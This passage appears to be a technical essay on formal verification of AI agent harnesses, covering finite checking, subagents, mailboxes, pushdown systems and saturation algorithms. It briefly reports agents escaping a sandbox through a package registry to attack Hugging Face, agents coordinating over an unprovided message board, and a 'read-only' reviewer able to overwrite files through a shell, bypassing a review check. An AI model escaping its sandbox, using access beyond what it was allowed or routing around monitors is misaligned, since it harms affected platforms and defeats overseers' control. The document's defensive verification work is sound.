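# Verifying AI agent systems that spawn subagents and use unbounded queues: what can be decided

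## What verification asks of an agent system, and when checking every state stops working

Formal verification means trying to prove that a system has a stated property in every possible run, whereas testing covers only some runs. Engineers have long used verification on processors, communication protocols and operating-system code, but its use on agent systems is newer. In an agent system, ordinary code connects a language model (a program trained to continue text) to files, commands, networks and other agents, so the model's output has effects in the world.

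### The parts of an agent system

A language model on its own only produces text. A program called the harness has to run the model, find the requested action in its output, carry it out and add the result to the text the model sees next. Anthropic's *Glossary* for its coding agent describes the division this way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A tool call is the model's request for one of the available actions, such as reading a file or running a shell command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a cycle in which the result of each tool call informs the model's next choice of tool. One of the tools may start a subagent, another agent that works in its own context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once) and returns a summary when it finishes. The harness also applies permission rules, which allow some calls, block others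 and require a person's consent for the rest.

The harness consists of rules that a person can read and a program can analyse. The model has no comparable description, since nobody can work out from billions of numerical weights what it will do with text it has never seen. Verification therefore usually assumes that the model may pick any action the harness permits at each step, whatever it has read. The question becomes what the harness makes possible, and a proof covers every model that could be used with it, including future versions and models that an attacker manipulates through instructions hidden in an email or a web page (prompt injection).

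Testing the model's own resistance gives much less assurance. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) points out that benchmarks of known attacks cannot show that all attacks fail, and cites work in which attacks adapted to the defence got past twelve recent defences. Better judgement by the model may not solve the problem either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has produced the same appearance. Any policy must give the action the same probability in both, so a policy that blocks more attacks also blocks more legitimate work.

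*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) applies an old idea from computer security, in which a small deterministic monitor authorises each action the model proposes. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction over the steps of a run that even an adversarial model never takes the system out of its safe states, provided that every action passes through the monitor. Dongol's machine-checked theorems let the attacker choose which content the model obeys and when, but they don't cover multi-agent systems or a model that times its obedience by looking at secrets or at the monitor's answers. *Lean4Agent* (2026) instead checks a workflow by assuming that a model step whose preconditions hold can also deliver its postconditions. This check is a reasonable way to find gaps in a design, but it gives no guarantee against a manipulated model.

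The proviso about the monitor matters in practice because a theorem about a harness holds only for actions that go through the harness. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model left an isolated test environment through its package registry and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the registry as a path that the monitor did not cover.

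### A finite example

Suppose a lead agent writes a report with three tools. The edit tool changes the draft, the review tool checks it, and the publish tool puts it on a public site and ends the run. The property to verify is that the agent never publishes a draft that hasn't been reviewed since its last edit. This requires only that a review took place. A proof about the harness can't show that the review was good, because that depends on the model.

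The harness enforces the property with one stored mark. Edit sets the mark to "unreviewed", review sets it to "reviewed", and publish fails unless the mark is "reviewed".

A configuration is everything that determines what a system can do next. For an agent one would expect this to include the whole conversation, but the arbitrary model removes the need. If the model may choose any permitted action after any text, the text makes no difference to what can happen next. What remains is the mark and whether the run has ended:

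```
start --> UNREVIEWED --review--> REVIEWED --publish--> PUBLISHED
               ^                    |
               +------- edit -------+
```

An edit in the first configuration, or a second review in the next, leaves the configuration unchanged. Configurations and the steps between them form a transition system. A checker begins with the starting configuration, adds every configuration one step away, and repeats until it finds nothing new. Here it finds three configurations. The fourth conceivable one, "published unreviewed", is not among them, so the property holds in every run, even though there are infinitely many runs because the agent can keep editing and reviewing indefinitely. Without the test before publish, the search would find the fourth configuration in a single step.

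Reachability is the question of whether some run leads to a given configuration, or to any configuration in a given set. The property in the example is a safety property: it states that something bad never happens. If a safety property fails, it fails at an identifiable point in a finite run, so it holds exactly when no bad configuration is reachable.

The example is less obvious when the lead agent gives the review to a subagent and keeps working. Suppose it has one reviewer at a time, and the harness sets the mark to "reviewed" whenever the reviewer returns. The property can now fail in four steps: the lead agent starts a reviewer, the lead agent edits the draft, the reviewer returns a verdict on the old text, and the lead agent publishes. A repaired harness accepts a review only if no edit has happened since the reviewer started. The configuration must now include what the reviewer is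 reading.

| Draft, reviewer | Edit | Start reviewer | Reviewer returns | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unreviewed, none | no change | unreviewed, on current draft | – | refused |
| unreviewed, on current draft | unreviewed, on old draft | – | reviewed, none | refused |
| unreviewed, on old draft | no change | – | unreviewed, none | refused |
| reviewed, none | unreviewed, none | reviewed, on current draft | – | published |
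| reviewed, on current draft | unreviewed, on old draft | – | reviewed, none | published |

The published configuration brings the total to six, and only a reviewed draft can be published. The repair works whichever models serve as the lead agent and the reviewer.

### Decidable questions and their cost

A verification question is decidable for a class of systems if one algorithm always stops and gives the right yes or no for every system in the class. It is undecidable if no such algorithm exists. For finite systems, listing the configurations is such an algorithm. The standard undecidable question is the halting problem, whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers it for every program, so any method that works for some programs fails for others (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

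A decidable problem can still take too much computation to solve in practice. If the harness in the example can run up to *k* reviewers at once, and we count how many are reading the current draft and how many an old one, there are at most (*k*+1)(*k*+2) configurations before publication. That is 6 for one reviewer, 132 for ten and about a million for a thousand. A computer can check a million quickly. But if the agents differ and we have to track each one separately, twenty agents with ten possible positions each give 10^20 combinations.

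Computer scientists state the time and memory that verification needs as a function of the size *n* of the system's description, roughly its number of states and rules, for the worst case in the class. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. If the time grows as *n*³, doubling the system's size multiplies it by eight, and systems with thousands of rules may still be feasible to check. Exponential space means that the memory needed may grow like 2^*n*. At *n* = 50, 2^*n* bits is about 140 terabytes, and at *n* = 100 it is far more than all the storage in the world. A program with that much memory may run for on the order of 2^(2^*n*) steps. Quanta Magazine's *An Easy-Sounding Problem Yields Numbers Too Big for Our Universe* gives the example of *n* = 5, where 2^*n* is 32 and 2^(2^*n*) is over 4 billion.

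The Ackermann function grows far faster still. Each value uses a faster-growing operation than the one before: A(1) = 1+1, A(2) = 2×2, A(3) = 3³ = 27, and A(4) is a tower of four fours, 4^(4^(4^4)), which has about 8 × 10^153 digits. The time needed to answer one natural question about counters that never drop below zero grows this fast. All these figures describe worst cases, so a tool may still settle a particular system in a second, but they limit what anyone can promise for the class as a whole.

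### How far finite checking has got

Many developers build agents with frameworks in which they define the workflow as a finite graph, with nodes for model calls, tools, routers and human approvals, and edges for the permitted transitions. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts this graph from four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and checks it before deployment.

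Six checks concern the shape of the graph. Every exit must be reachable from the entry, and every reachable node must have a path to some exit. Every node except an exit must have an outgoing edge. Edges out of a router must be conditional, tool nodes must declare their tools, and the graph must contain a human approval step. An optional stricter version of the last check deletes all the human nodes and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. If one is, some path to it avoids every human node.

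To check rules about the order of events, Agentproof turns each rule into a small finite automaton. It then searches the pairs of graph node and automaton state, using the same exhaustive method as in the publishing example. The largest such search in the evaluation covered 24 pairs.

Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 test workflows themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each, and deliberately included typical defects. Five had a structural defect, such as a brainstorming group that could never reach its exit. Ten had no human gate, which is arguably fine for some low-risk workflows. The counts are evidence that the tool finds such defects, but they don't measure how common the defects are. The exhaustive search found that one workflow lacked a review step after an email draft, which ten random runs of that workflow did not reveal. Speed is not a problem at this size. On synthetic graphs, the structural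 checks took 4 milliseconds at 1,000 nodes and 104.7 milliseconds at 5,000, though these timings exclude the search over event rules.

Agentproof follows every edge in the graph, even a conditional one whose condition never holds at run time, so it misses no violation in the graph but may raise false alarms. In the publishing example, the search would ignore the harness's test of the mark before publish and report a fault. None of Agentproof's seven rule patterns seems to express the property directly. The nearest requires a review after an edit, but it is violated only if a second edit comes before the review, so a run that edits once and publishes immediately would pass. A hand-written automaton with three states would express the property, and the same search could use it. The verdict also depends on how the tool extracts the graph. In LangGraph, for example, it recognises a human step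 by the word "human" in its name.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

### What breaks finiteness

Xavier and colleagues note that their check before deployment does not cover a framework that changes the graph during a run, for example by adding agents. Listing every state stops working at about this point. In the publishing example, if there is no limit on reviewers, any number of them can still be reading an old draft, so the search may never run out of new configurations.

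Other parts of a harness grow in different ways. An agent may start a subagent and wait for it, and the subagent may do the same. The harness must then keep track of every unfinished caller. If the depth of these calls has no limit, the result is a pushdown system, which is a finite-state machine with an unbounded stack. If any number of agents can run in the background, the model needs counters, which leads to Petri nets. Messages between agents can pile up in queues, where their order matters as well as their number. Files and notes can hold text of any length.

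Real computers are finite, but an unbounded model is often the more practical choice for verification. Kang and Kim argue that a machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states, so its safety is decidable in principle, but that nobody could carry out the check. A laptop with 16 gigabytes has about 137 billion bits. The algorithms for unbounded models do not go through the configurations one by one, and the computation they need does not depend on how much memory the machine has.

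### What undecidability does and does not rule out

Undecidability is a property of a question about a whole class of systems. Any one system is either safe or unsafe, and someone may well find a proof of which it is. Kang and Kim note that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but that this does not prevent a proof that a particular program is safe. They also prove that however well a model has learned to look for violations, if it stops searching by a computable rule, it will report "none found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

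Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, argue that agent loops with external memory and recursive tool use can carry out any computation, and that predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action is therefore equivalent to the halting problem. Their proof supposes a verifier that always correctly labels an agent safe or unsafe. For any program M and input *w*, one can write an agent whose prompt tells it to ignore all outside instructions, simulate M on *w*, and delete the root directory if and only if M halts. The verifier's answer would then determine whether M halts, which no algorithm can do for every M.

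The argument works as a statement about all agents, but it needs a model that follows its prompt without error for as long as M runs, with as much memory as M requires. An arbitrary model, by contrast, may output anything. The other question, for the same agent, is whether the harness permits the delete call in some reachable configuration. If it does, the agent is unsafe from the first step, and if the harness always refuses the call, the agent is safe. Neither result depends on whether M halts, and for a harness with finitely many configurations, searching them gives the answer.

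Because the arbitrary-model check answers a different question, it can reject agents that are harmless in the sense of Shi and colleagues. For example, it rejects an agent whose M never halts if the harness lets that agent make the delete call. An "unsafe" verdict means that the harness leaves the action possible, with no estimate of how likely it is. This seems the right trade-off for a system that reads untrusted text, and Shi and colleagues conclude that managing permissions is the most practical route to verifiable constraints.

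The harness can still make reachability undecidable. A state is reachable if some run leads to it, so the halting problem reduces to reachability if the harness's rules and storage force every run that gets far enough to simulate M faithfully, whatever the model does. Two finite-state agents that exchange messages through unbounded first-in, first-out queues are enough for this.

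## Finding what can grow in a real agent system

A verifier proves properties of a formal model of the harness, so the proof covers only what the model contains. The verifier therefore starts by listing everything the harness stores, queues or has to remember about unfinished calls. For each item, the verifier determines whether it can grow without limit, in what order its contents come out, and what reads them.

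The right model for an item that can grow depends on the order in which its entries come out. A stack fits if the newest comes out first, a FIFO queue if the oldest does, and counters are enough if entries may come out in any order. Whether the item has to be in the formal model at all depends on what reads it, and checking this often saves the most work.

### Claude Code, item by item

Claude Code is a good first case because Anthropic documents its rules in detail. A harness can start a subagent with a waiting call, where the caller does nothing until the subagent returns, or with a background spawn, where the caller carries on. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, subagents started from the main conversation run in the background by default, and their results arrive as notifications in a later turn. In an interactive session, the language model cannot choose to wait unless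 the user turns off a setting called fork mode.

A subagent can start its own subagents. By default, the caller waits for each subagent's report, so nested calls form a chain of unfinished callers. Claude Code limits this chain to a few layers by withholding the tool that starts subagents from those in the last layer.

Claude Code also limits how many subagents can run at once. It checks this limit when the language model starts a new subagent, but not when a finished subagent resumes. A session may start any number of subagents in total, so the language model could start them in batches, let each batch finish and then resume them all. These rules don't bound how many would then be running.

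Agents can also message each other by name or ID, using a tool called SendMessage. A message to a finished subagent resumes it with its full conversation history. Claude Code refuses to deliver a message if a newer agent has taken over a name that the conversation used earlier. To do this, it must keep a table of which agent each name reached, and that table can grow with the number of named agents.

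Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which several full instances work together under a lead. Each instance has a mailbox, a file of structured text. Anthropic doesn't state a maximum length or a delivery order for mailboxes. A cautious verifier assumes that mailboxes have no limit and that messages may arrive in any order, because a formal model that allows any order includes every run of a harness that delivers messages in sequence.

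Most messages are free text for the recipient, but the harness acts on some of them. A teammate in read-only planning mode sends the lead a request to approve its plan, and Claude Code grants the request as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. A verifier who relied on the name "plan approval" would wrongly include a review by the lead in the formal model.

Teams also share a task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and the harness prevents agents from claiming a task until all the tasks it depends on are marked completed. Agents set these marks themselves, so the harness can't guarantee that the earlier work is actually finished.

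A subagent can also have a memory directory that persists across conversations. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main file enter the context at the start, but the subagent can open the rest with its file tools.

| Item | Can it grow without limit? | Order | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished callers | no, the user sets a depth | last in, first out | harness |
| Running subagents | yes, through resuming | any | harness |
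| Table of agent names | yes | lookup by name | harness |
| Mailboxes | no limit documented | none documented | language model; harness for structured messages |
| Shared task list | no limit documented | any, subject to dependencies | harness for status and dependencies; language model for descriptions |
| Memory files | yes | any | language model |
| Saved conversations | yes, until cleanup | whole, on resuming | language model |

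The wording of the documentation helps fill in the last column. Sentences about "Claude Code" usually describe a rule that the program enforces, while sentences about "Claude" describe what the language model tends to do. For example, an attempt to exceed the limit on running subagents fails, and Claude gets an error message with an instruction not to retry. Only the failure belongs in the formal model. Project instructions in CLAUDE.md don't belong there either, because Anthropic describes them as context, not enforced configuration. A line such as "never publish without a review" therefore doesn't rule out any run.

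### The same questions for other harnesses

OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes an API feature that sets no fixed limit on the depth of the agent tree or the total number of subagents, though it does limit how many are active at once. An agent starts a subagent with one action and waits with another, which pauses it until something arrives in its mailbox. Nothing makes a parent wait for its children, so a formal model based on a stack would leave out real runs, even though agent names such as /root/reviewer/tester look like a call stack.

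OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is more restrictive. It allows one level of nesting by default, and when many agents are running, it waits for all the requested results before returning a combined response (OpenAI, *Subagents*).

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent whose subagents can delegate further, to a fixed depth. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, a subagent announces its result to its direct parent, which combines its children's results before announcing its own. Agents that may delegate also get tools for listing sessions and reading their histories. A verifier who modelled only the announcements would miss this second path for information.

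The order in which an agent reads its messages also needs checking, because a queue may not be first-in, first-out (FIFO). GitHub's software development kit for its Copilot agent has two ways to deliver a message to a busy session. One holds the message until the current turn ends, and the other inserts it into the current turn. If a program uses both, a later message can be read first, so a FIFO queue would be the wrong formal model.

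### Two published classifications

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li et al., 2025, revised January 2026) classifies agents by the memory that the harness lets them keep between steps. At each step, the agent receives a perception, such as a user message or a tool's output, and produces an action. Perceptions and actions each come from a finite alphabet. The language model picks among the actions that the architecture enables, and a trace is the resulting sequence of perception–action pairs.

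Their definitions differ in what a single move may depend on:

- A *Regular Agent* has a finite set of control states, and the harness ensures that all persistent information that can influence later control decisions is part of that state. A move has the form (*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *u*): in state *s*, after perception *a*, the agent takes action *u* and enters state *s′*.
- A *Context-Free Agent* also has one unbounded stack. A move (*s*, *z*, *a*) → (*s′*, *β*, *u*) looks at the top symbol *z* and replaces it with a string *β*, which may be empty.
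- A *TC Agent* (for "Turing-complete", able to carry out any computation) has a store that can grow without bound and that it can read and write at any address.

For each class, a theorem describes the set of traces that have nonzero probability. For Regular Agents the set is regular, so a finite-state machine can recognise it. For Context-Free Agents it is context-free, so a machine with one stack can recognise it. For TC Agents it is recursively enumerable, so a program can list the traces one after another, but there may be no program that decides whether a given trace is in the set.

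They also state that every recursively enumerable set is the trace set of some TC Agent. Taken literally, this can't be right, because every prefix of a possible trace is also a possible trace, and many recursively enumerable sets lack that property. The claim would hold with a convention for which runs count as complete, and reachability for TC Agents is undecidable either way.

The proof for Regular Agents uses a map that sorts all concrete configurations into finitely many groups. The map is exact if, for any two configurations in the same group, every perception allows the same moves from both, and those moves lead to the same groups. The groups can then serve as the states of a finite machine that accepts exactly the possible traces.

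Koohestani and colleagues compare three designs for an agent asked to book a flight to London for under $500, all using the same tools. The finite design has slots for destination, date and budget, followed by a confirmation state and a booking state, and a checker can bound the probability that it books without the user's confirmation. The stack design starts with a frame for planning the trip. If the user wants the calendar checked first, the agent pushes a frame for that subtask, finishes it and returns to the plan, and later does the same for the flight search and the booking. In the third design, the agent collects files and notes, rereads them freely and may search forever. They recommend the weakest class that can do the job.

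They also consider several agents together. Agents with finite memory still form a finite system, but if they share an unbounded read/write store they can simulate any program. (Their similar claim for agents with a stack each does not hold in general.)

The results assume that the language model has a bounded context, that nothing outside the declared memory affects control decisions, and that the model gives every enabled action some chance of being chosen. The last assumption makes the set of possible traces the same as for an arbitrary model.

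*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) models an agent working on a graph of goals. Each node holds a goal and a response, both from finite sets, and the agent sees only the node in focus and a fixed number of neighbours. It may create a node, write a response and move to a neighbouring node, or stop. This "Quest Graph" can simulate any Turing machine, an abstract computer with an unlimited tape, because a line of nodes can serve as the tape.

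Many agents work in a more restricted way, breaking a task into subtasks and finishing each one before returning to its parent. Viriyasuthee models this as a Finite Quest Decision Process, in which new nodes are children of the current node, each node has a limited number of children, and the agent cannot rewrite earlier responses. This system is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, a machine with one stack and at most one possible move at a time. If the agent can create several subtasks before choosing which to pursue, the system is equivalent to a nondeterministic pushdown automaton.

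Letting the agent retrieve its earlier results makes the system Turing-complete again if the system can distinguish an unlimited number of results. Retrieval adds no power when there are only finitely many references. Viriyasuthee places common forms of document retrieval in this weaker group.

If each of *N* subtasks depends on all the earlier ones, an agent that can't look up old results has to recompute them, which takes at least 2^(*N*−1) operations, or about half a million for 20 subtasks. With retrieval, the number grows only like *N*² log *N*, so developers have good reason to give agents notes.

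Viriyasuthee assumes that the language model acting as the control of the simulated Turing machine is deterministic and has a finite context. The Turing machine runs correctly only if the language model follows its program at every step.

### Data that only the language model reads

By either classification, an agent that keeps a growing file of notes and rereads it at will can be as powerful as any computer. This is often too pessimistic for verification with an arbitrary model, because neither classification takes into account whether the harness ever reads the notes. If it doesn't, the notes can be left out for the same reason the conversation was left out of the publishing example, and that reason can be made exact.

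We can divide a configuration into two parts, *h* and *d*. *h* is everything the harness uses to determine which actions to allow and what they do. *d* is the rest, text that reaches only the language model. We can then compare the real system with a reduced one that keeps *h* and drops *d*.

1. Suppose the real system can go from (*h*, *d*) to (*h′*, *d′*) by some action. The harness allowed the action and computed *h′* without looking at *d*, so the reduced system can go from *h* to *h′* by the same action.
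2. Suppose the reduced system can go from *h* to *h′* by some action. In the real system an arbitrary model may choose that action whatever *d* contains, so the real system can also reach *h′*.

Induction on the number of steps shows that both systems reach exactly the same values of *h*. If the property concerns only *h*, dropping *d* does not cause missed violations or false alarms.

In the terms of Koohestani and colleagues, forgetting *d* is exact for actions. But their traces also record what the agent reads, and reading a file returns what someone wrote to it, so the notes matter for full traces. An agent can therefore belong to their most powerful class and still have only finitely many values of *h*.

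This applies to their third booking design. If the harness stores one mark for "the user has confirmed" and refuses to book without it, the checker has to track the mark but can ignore the notes, however long they get. The same is true of retrieval in Viriyasuthee's system. The moves available to the agent depend on the shape of the tree and on which subtasks are finished, and the retrieved text only affects which of those moves the agent chooses. A formal model with one stack is therefore enough when the language model is arbitrary.

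Data belongs in *h* if the harness's behaviour depends on it, but the harness can read a file without that being the case. Claude Code scans every subagent's report before passing it on and marks text that imitates its own system messages. The scan doesn't change which tool calls Claude Code allows, so the reports can still go into *d*. Claude Code also runs scripts called hooks at set points, for instance before a tool call, which they can block. Anthropic gives an example of a hook that blocks shell commands containing database words such as INSERT or DELETE. That hook looks only at the command, but a hook that read the notes file before deciding would move the notes into *h*.

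The files that define types of subagent belong in *h* from the start, even though they look like harmless text. They are Markdown documents that list, among other things, which tools each type may use. Claude Code watches the folders that hold them and applies changes within seconds, so an agent can change what the harness will do next by saving a text file, unless a permission rule keeps agents from writing there.

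In one permission mode of Claude Code, a classifier reviews each message between agents and can block it, so delivery depends on the message's text. The verifier can treat the classifier as arbitrary too, assuming that it may deliver or block any message. This over-approximation keeps the proof sound, but the proof then cannot rely on the classifier's judgement.

### How a queue of text becomes a counter

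Suppose a mailbox delivers plain text in the order sent, and an agent that asks for a message waits until there is one (a blocking receive). The harness never inspects the text, so the text belongs in *d*. Only whether the agent can proceed remains in *h*, and that depends only on the number of messages waiting.

| Step | Mailbox | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| start | empty | 0 |
| lead sends "check the dates" | "check the dates" | 1 |
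| lead sends "then the prices" | "check the dates", "then the prices" | 2 |
| worker receives | "then the prices" | 1 |
| worker receives | empty | 0 |
| worker tries to receive | empty | 0, worker waits |

Sending a message adds one to the counter, and receiving one subtracts one, which is possible only when the counter is at least one. The formal model doesn't track the order of the messages because it no longer distinguishes between them. A Petri net has counters of this kind, which steps can raise and lower but cannot test for zero. Reachability is decidable for Petri nets, unlike for general systems with FIFO queues.

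The reduction depends on the receive operation. If an agent can check its mailbox, get the answer "no messages" and continue, and only the language model receives that answer, then the mailbox never blocks an agent and even the counter is unnecessary. If the harness allows some action only when the mailbox is empty, it tests the counter for zero, which a plain Petri net cannot express.

Waiting for a whole group of subagents can also be a zero test. In an interactive session, a Claude Code subagent that has launched background subagents can finish only when the number of outstanding results is zero. If that number has no bound, the verifier can drop the test and let the parent subagent finish early, which keeps proofs sound but may produce false alarms.

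The formal model has to record the kind of each message the harness acts on, such as a request to shut down. If these messages may arrive in any order, one counter per kind is enough. If they arrive in the order sent, the model has to keep the sequence of kinds, so it again needs a FIFO queue.

### When the property is about content

The argument for dropping *d* required a property that concerns only *h*, but many security properties are about the text itself. To verify that a worker never posts publicly after reading customer data, for example, the checker has to label each message "customer" or "general" and track which label each receive returns.

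Suppose the lead sends a general message and then a customer message, and the harness lets the worker read one message, post and stop. With a FIFO mailbox, the worker reads only the general message, so the system is safe. If the model replaces the mailbox with two counters, one per label, it loses the message order. The worker could then read the customer message first, and the checker would report a violation that can't happen. To avoid this false alarm, the model has to keep the labels in order, which requires a FIFO queue over a two-letter alphabet. Reachability for systems with such queues is undecidable in general.

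Passwords and access tokens need labels for a related reason. An arbitrary model may output any text, including a password it has never seen, so a harness that protects an action with a secret will look unsafe. The verifier has to use labels to track which agents have read the secret, and assume that the others cannot guess it.

### Channels missing from the inventory

If the real system can take a step that the formal model lacks, the proof doesn't apply to that system, even if its conclusion is true. Such steps often come from a tool that can do more than its role suggests. For example, Anthropic includes a sample code reviewer, described as read-only, that has no dedicated tools for editing or writing files but can still overwrite them through Bash, a general command shell.

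In the publishing example, this reviewer could work in the same folder as the lead agent, overwrite the draft with a shell command, and then return its verdict. Because the lead has not used the edit tool since the review began, the harness would mark the draft "reviewed", and the lead would publish text that nobody has checked. The search through six configurations was correct, but it covered only changes made with the edit tool. Shared folders are common. In OpenAI's service for hosted agents, for example, the coordinator and its subagents share one filesystem whenever they have an environment for files and commands.

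Software updates can also make an inventory wrong. In the first week of August 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code in which separate sessions can message each other. The feature is on by default in sessions that meet its requirements, and the receiving session may deliver a message, refuse it, or hold it until the user approves it or the settings change (Anthropic, 2026). The update therefore added a message channel and a store of held messages, both of which would be missing from an inventory made in July.

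Changing a default setting can change which formal model fits the system. When fork mode became the default, subagent calls that the main conversation of an interactive session used to wait for became background spawns, and a model built around a call stack no longer fitted them. The inventory should therefore record the version and settings it describes, and someone has to repeat it after each update.

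Agents may also find channels that no documentation lists. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation the month before had coordinated through a message board that nobody had provided for them. Such a board invalidates a proof that depends on keeping agents apart, such as a proof that one agent's secrets never reach another, but not a proof that lets every agent take any permitted action at any time, which covers whatever the agents might agree to do. For properties that depend on separation, the inventory should start from what the sandbox and the network let agents reach, because a list of the harness's features will leave out channels that agents can improvise.

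## Subagents the parent waits for: checking with a pushdown system

A waiting call suspends the calling agent until its subagent returns, and the subagent may make a waiting call of its own. The agent suspended last resumes first, so the harness's records of where each agent stopped form a stack. The stack has one entry per unfinished agent, and only the agent at the top can act.

Many agent designs fit this description. Viriyasuthee shows that a machine with one stack can model ReAct, a widely used pattern in which a language model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The same holds for Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and chooses among them. A proof for unlimited nesting also covers a harness that limits the depth, as Claude Code does, because the limit only removes possible runs.

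### The publishing example with nested agents

The harness in the publishing example refused to publish unless the mark was "reviewed". Suppose a designer drops that test and relies on the order of the steps. Every agent, lead or subagent, follows the same routine and is in one of three stages. In stage W it works on its text, in stage P it is about to publish, and in stage D it has delegated a part and is waiting. All agents share one mark, which is u (unreviewed) or r (reviewed). The run starts with a single agent in stage W and the mark at u. With *f* standing for either value of the mark, the harness has four rules:

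```
1.  (f, W) --> (f, W D)     start a subagent and wait
2.  (f, W) --> (r, P)       get a review
3.  (f, P) --> (f, empty)   publish and return
4.  (f, D) --> (u, P)       merge the subagent's text, go straight to publishing
```

In rule 1, the new subagent's W sits on top of its parent's D. The language model's output determines whether rule 1 or rule 2 applies, and the verifier allows either one every time. Edits in stage W need no rule, because the mark is always u when an agent is in that stage.

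The bad situation is an agent in stage P while the mark is u, since its next step publishes unreviewed text. A single agent never gets there, because its only way into stage P is a review. With one subagent, four steps are enough:

| Step | Mark | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|
| start | u | W |
| lead starts a subagent | u | W D |
| subagent gets a review | r | P D |
| subagent publishes its part and returns | r | D |
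| lead merges the part into its draft | u | P |

The merge changes the lead's draft after the only review. The repair is to replace rule 4 with (*f*, D) → (u, W), which sends the lead back to work, so it needs a review before publishing. Testing the repaired harness with one, two or three levels of subagents would find no fault, but it would not rule out a fault with four.

### The formal model

A pushdown system has a finite set of control states, a finite stack alphabet and a finite set of rules. A rule (*p*, *A*) → (*q*, *w*) applies when the control state is *p* and the top stack symbol is *A*. It changes the state to *q* and replaces *A* with the string *w*. A configuration is a pair (*p*, *v*) of a control state and a whole stack, and the rule allows the step from (*p*, *Av*) to (*q*, *wv*) for every *v*. The pair (*p*, *A*) is the head of the configuration (*p*, *Av*). The string *w*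 is empty for a return, has one symbol for an ordinary step and has two for a call. The publishing example has two control states, three stack symbols and eight rules, two for each line above.

*Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems* (Carayol and Hague, 2014) describes the usual encoding of programs, which also works for harnesses. The control state holds the data that all agents share, and each agent's stack symbol holds its own data. Ten shared yes/no flags give 1,024 control states, but a deeper stack does not make the system's description any larger.

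### Searching backwards from the bad configurations

The publishing example has infinitely many reachable configurations, among them (u, W), (u, WD) and (u, WDD), so a checker can't list them all. It can instead describe an infinite set of configurations with a finite automaton that has one starting node for each control state and reads the stack from top to bottom. The automaton accepts a configuration if some path from the starting node for the configuration's control state reads the whole stack and ends in an accepting node.

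In the example, the automaton for the bad configurations has nodes u and r and an accepting node called *bad*. An edge labelled P leads from u to *bad*, and *bad* has loops labelled W, P and D. The automaton accepts exactly the configurations with mark u and P on top of the stack, whatever lies below.

The goal is an automaton that accepts every configuration from which a bad one is reachable. Adding predecessors one step at a time may never finish. Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler (1997), in *Reachability Analysis of Pushdown Automata*, give a system with one state *p*, one symbol *A* and a single rule that removes *A*. Starting from the empty stack, the first round of the search adds the stack *A*, the second adds *AA*, and there is always another. Their saturation method adds edges to the automaton, and here a single loop labelled *A* accepts stacks of every height at once. The method has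 one rule:

> If the system has a rule (*p*, *A*) → (*q*, *w*), and the automaton can already read *w* from node *q* to some node *s*, add an edge labelled *A* from *p* to *s*.

For the faulty harness, four additions are enough to find the error.

| Harness rule | Path already in the automaton | New edge | Meaning of the new edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (r, P) → (r, empty) | r to r, reading nothing | r –P→ r | an agent about to publish with mark r returns with mark r |
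| (u, W) → (r, P) | r –P→ r | u –W→ r | a working agent can return with mark r |
| (r, D) → (u, P) | u –P→ *bad* | r –D→ *bad* | a parent that resumes with mark r can reach a bad configuration |
| (u, W) → (u, W D) | u –W→ r –D→ *bad* | u –W→ *bad* | a working agent can reach a bad configuration |

The automaton now accepts the start (u, W), so the harness is unsafe. Each edge came from a harness rule, and tracing the edges back to their rules gives the four-step run in the earlier table. Carayol and Hague cite a general method for recovering such runs.

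For the repaired harness, the procedure adds six edges and stops. Rule 3 adds u –P→ u and r –P→ r. Rule 2 then adds W edges from both u and r to r, and the new rule 4 adds D edges from both to r. Rule 1 adds nothing, because the path that reads W and then D from either node ends at r, and both edges the rule requires are already there. The only W edge from u leads to r, which is not an accepting node, so the automaton rejects (u, W) and the repaired harness is safe at every depth of nesting.

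The method always stops because it adds edges but never nodes. All new edges start at a control state, so the example can have at most 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 edges from u and r.

The result is also exact. Suppose the automaton accepts (*q*, *wv*) by reading *w* to a node *s* and then *v* to an accepting node. The new edge then lets it accept the predecessor (*p*, *Av*), so it misses no predecessor. Every configuration it accepts can also reach a bad one, which follows from two invariants stated by Carayol and Hague. An edge labelled *A* from control state *p* to control state *q* appears only if the system can start in *p* with *A* on top and remove it, ending in *q*. An edge labelled *A* from *p* to any other node *s* appears only if, for every stack *v* that the automaton accepts from *s*, the configuration (*p*, *Av*) can reach a bad one. Both invariants need an initial automaton with no edges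 into the control states. Alur, Bouajjani and Esparza warn in *Model Checking Procedural Programs* that the algorithm is incorrect without this condition, which a checker can always meet by adding nodes.

Carayol and Hague credit Büchi with the theorem that a finite automaton can describe all the configurations a pushdown system can reach, though his procedure took exponential time. Caucal found the first polynomial-time procedure. Bouajjani and colleagues then adapted the technique to verification, as did Finkel, Willems and Wolper, independently, in *A Direct Symbolic Approach to Model Checking Pushdown Systems* (1997).

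### Cost, and summaries as the same idea

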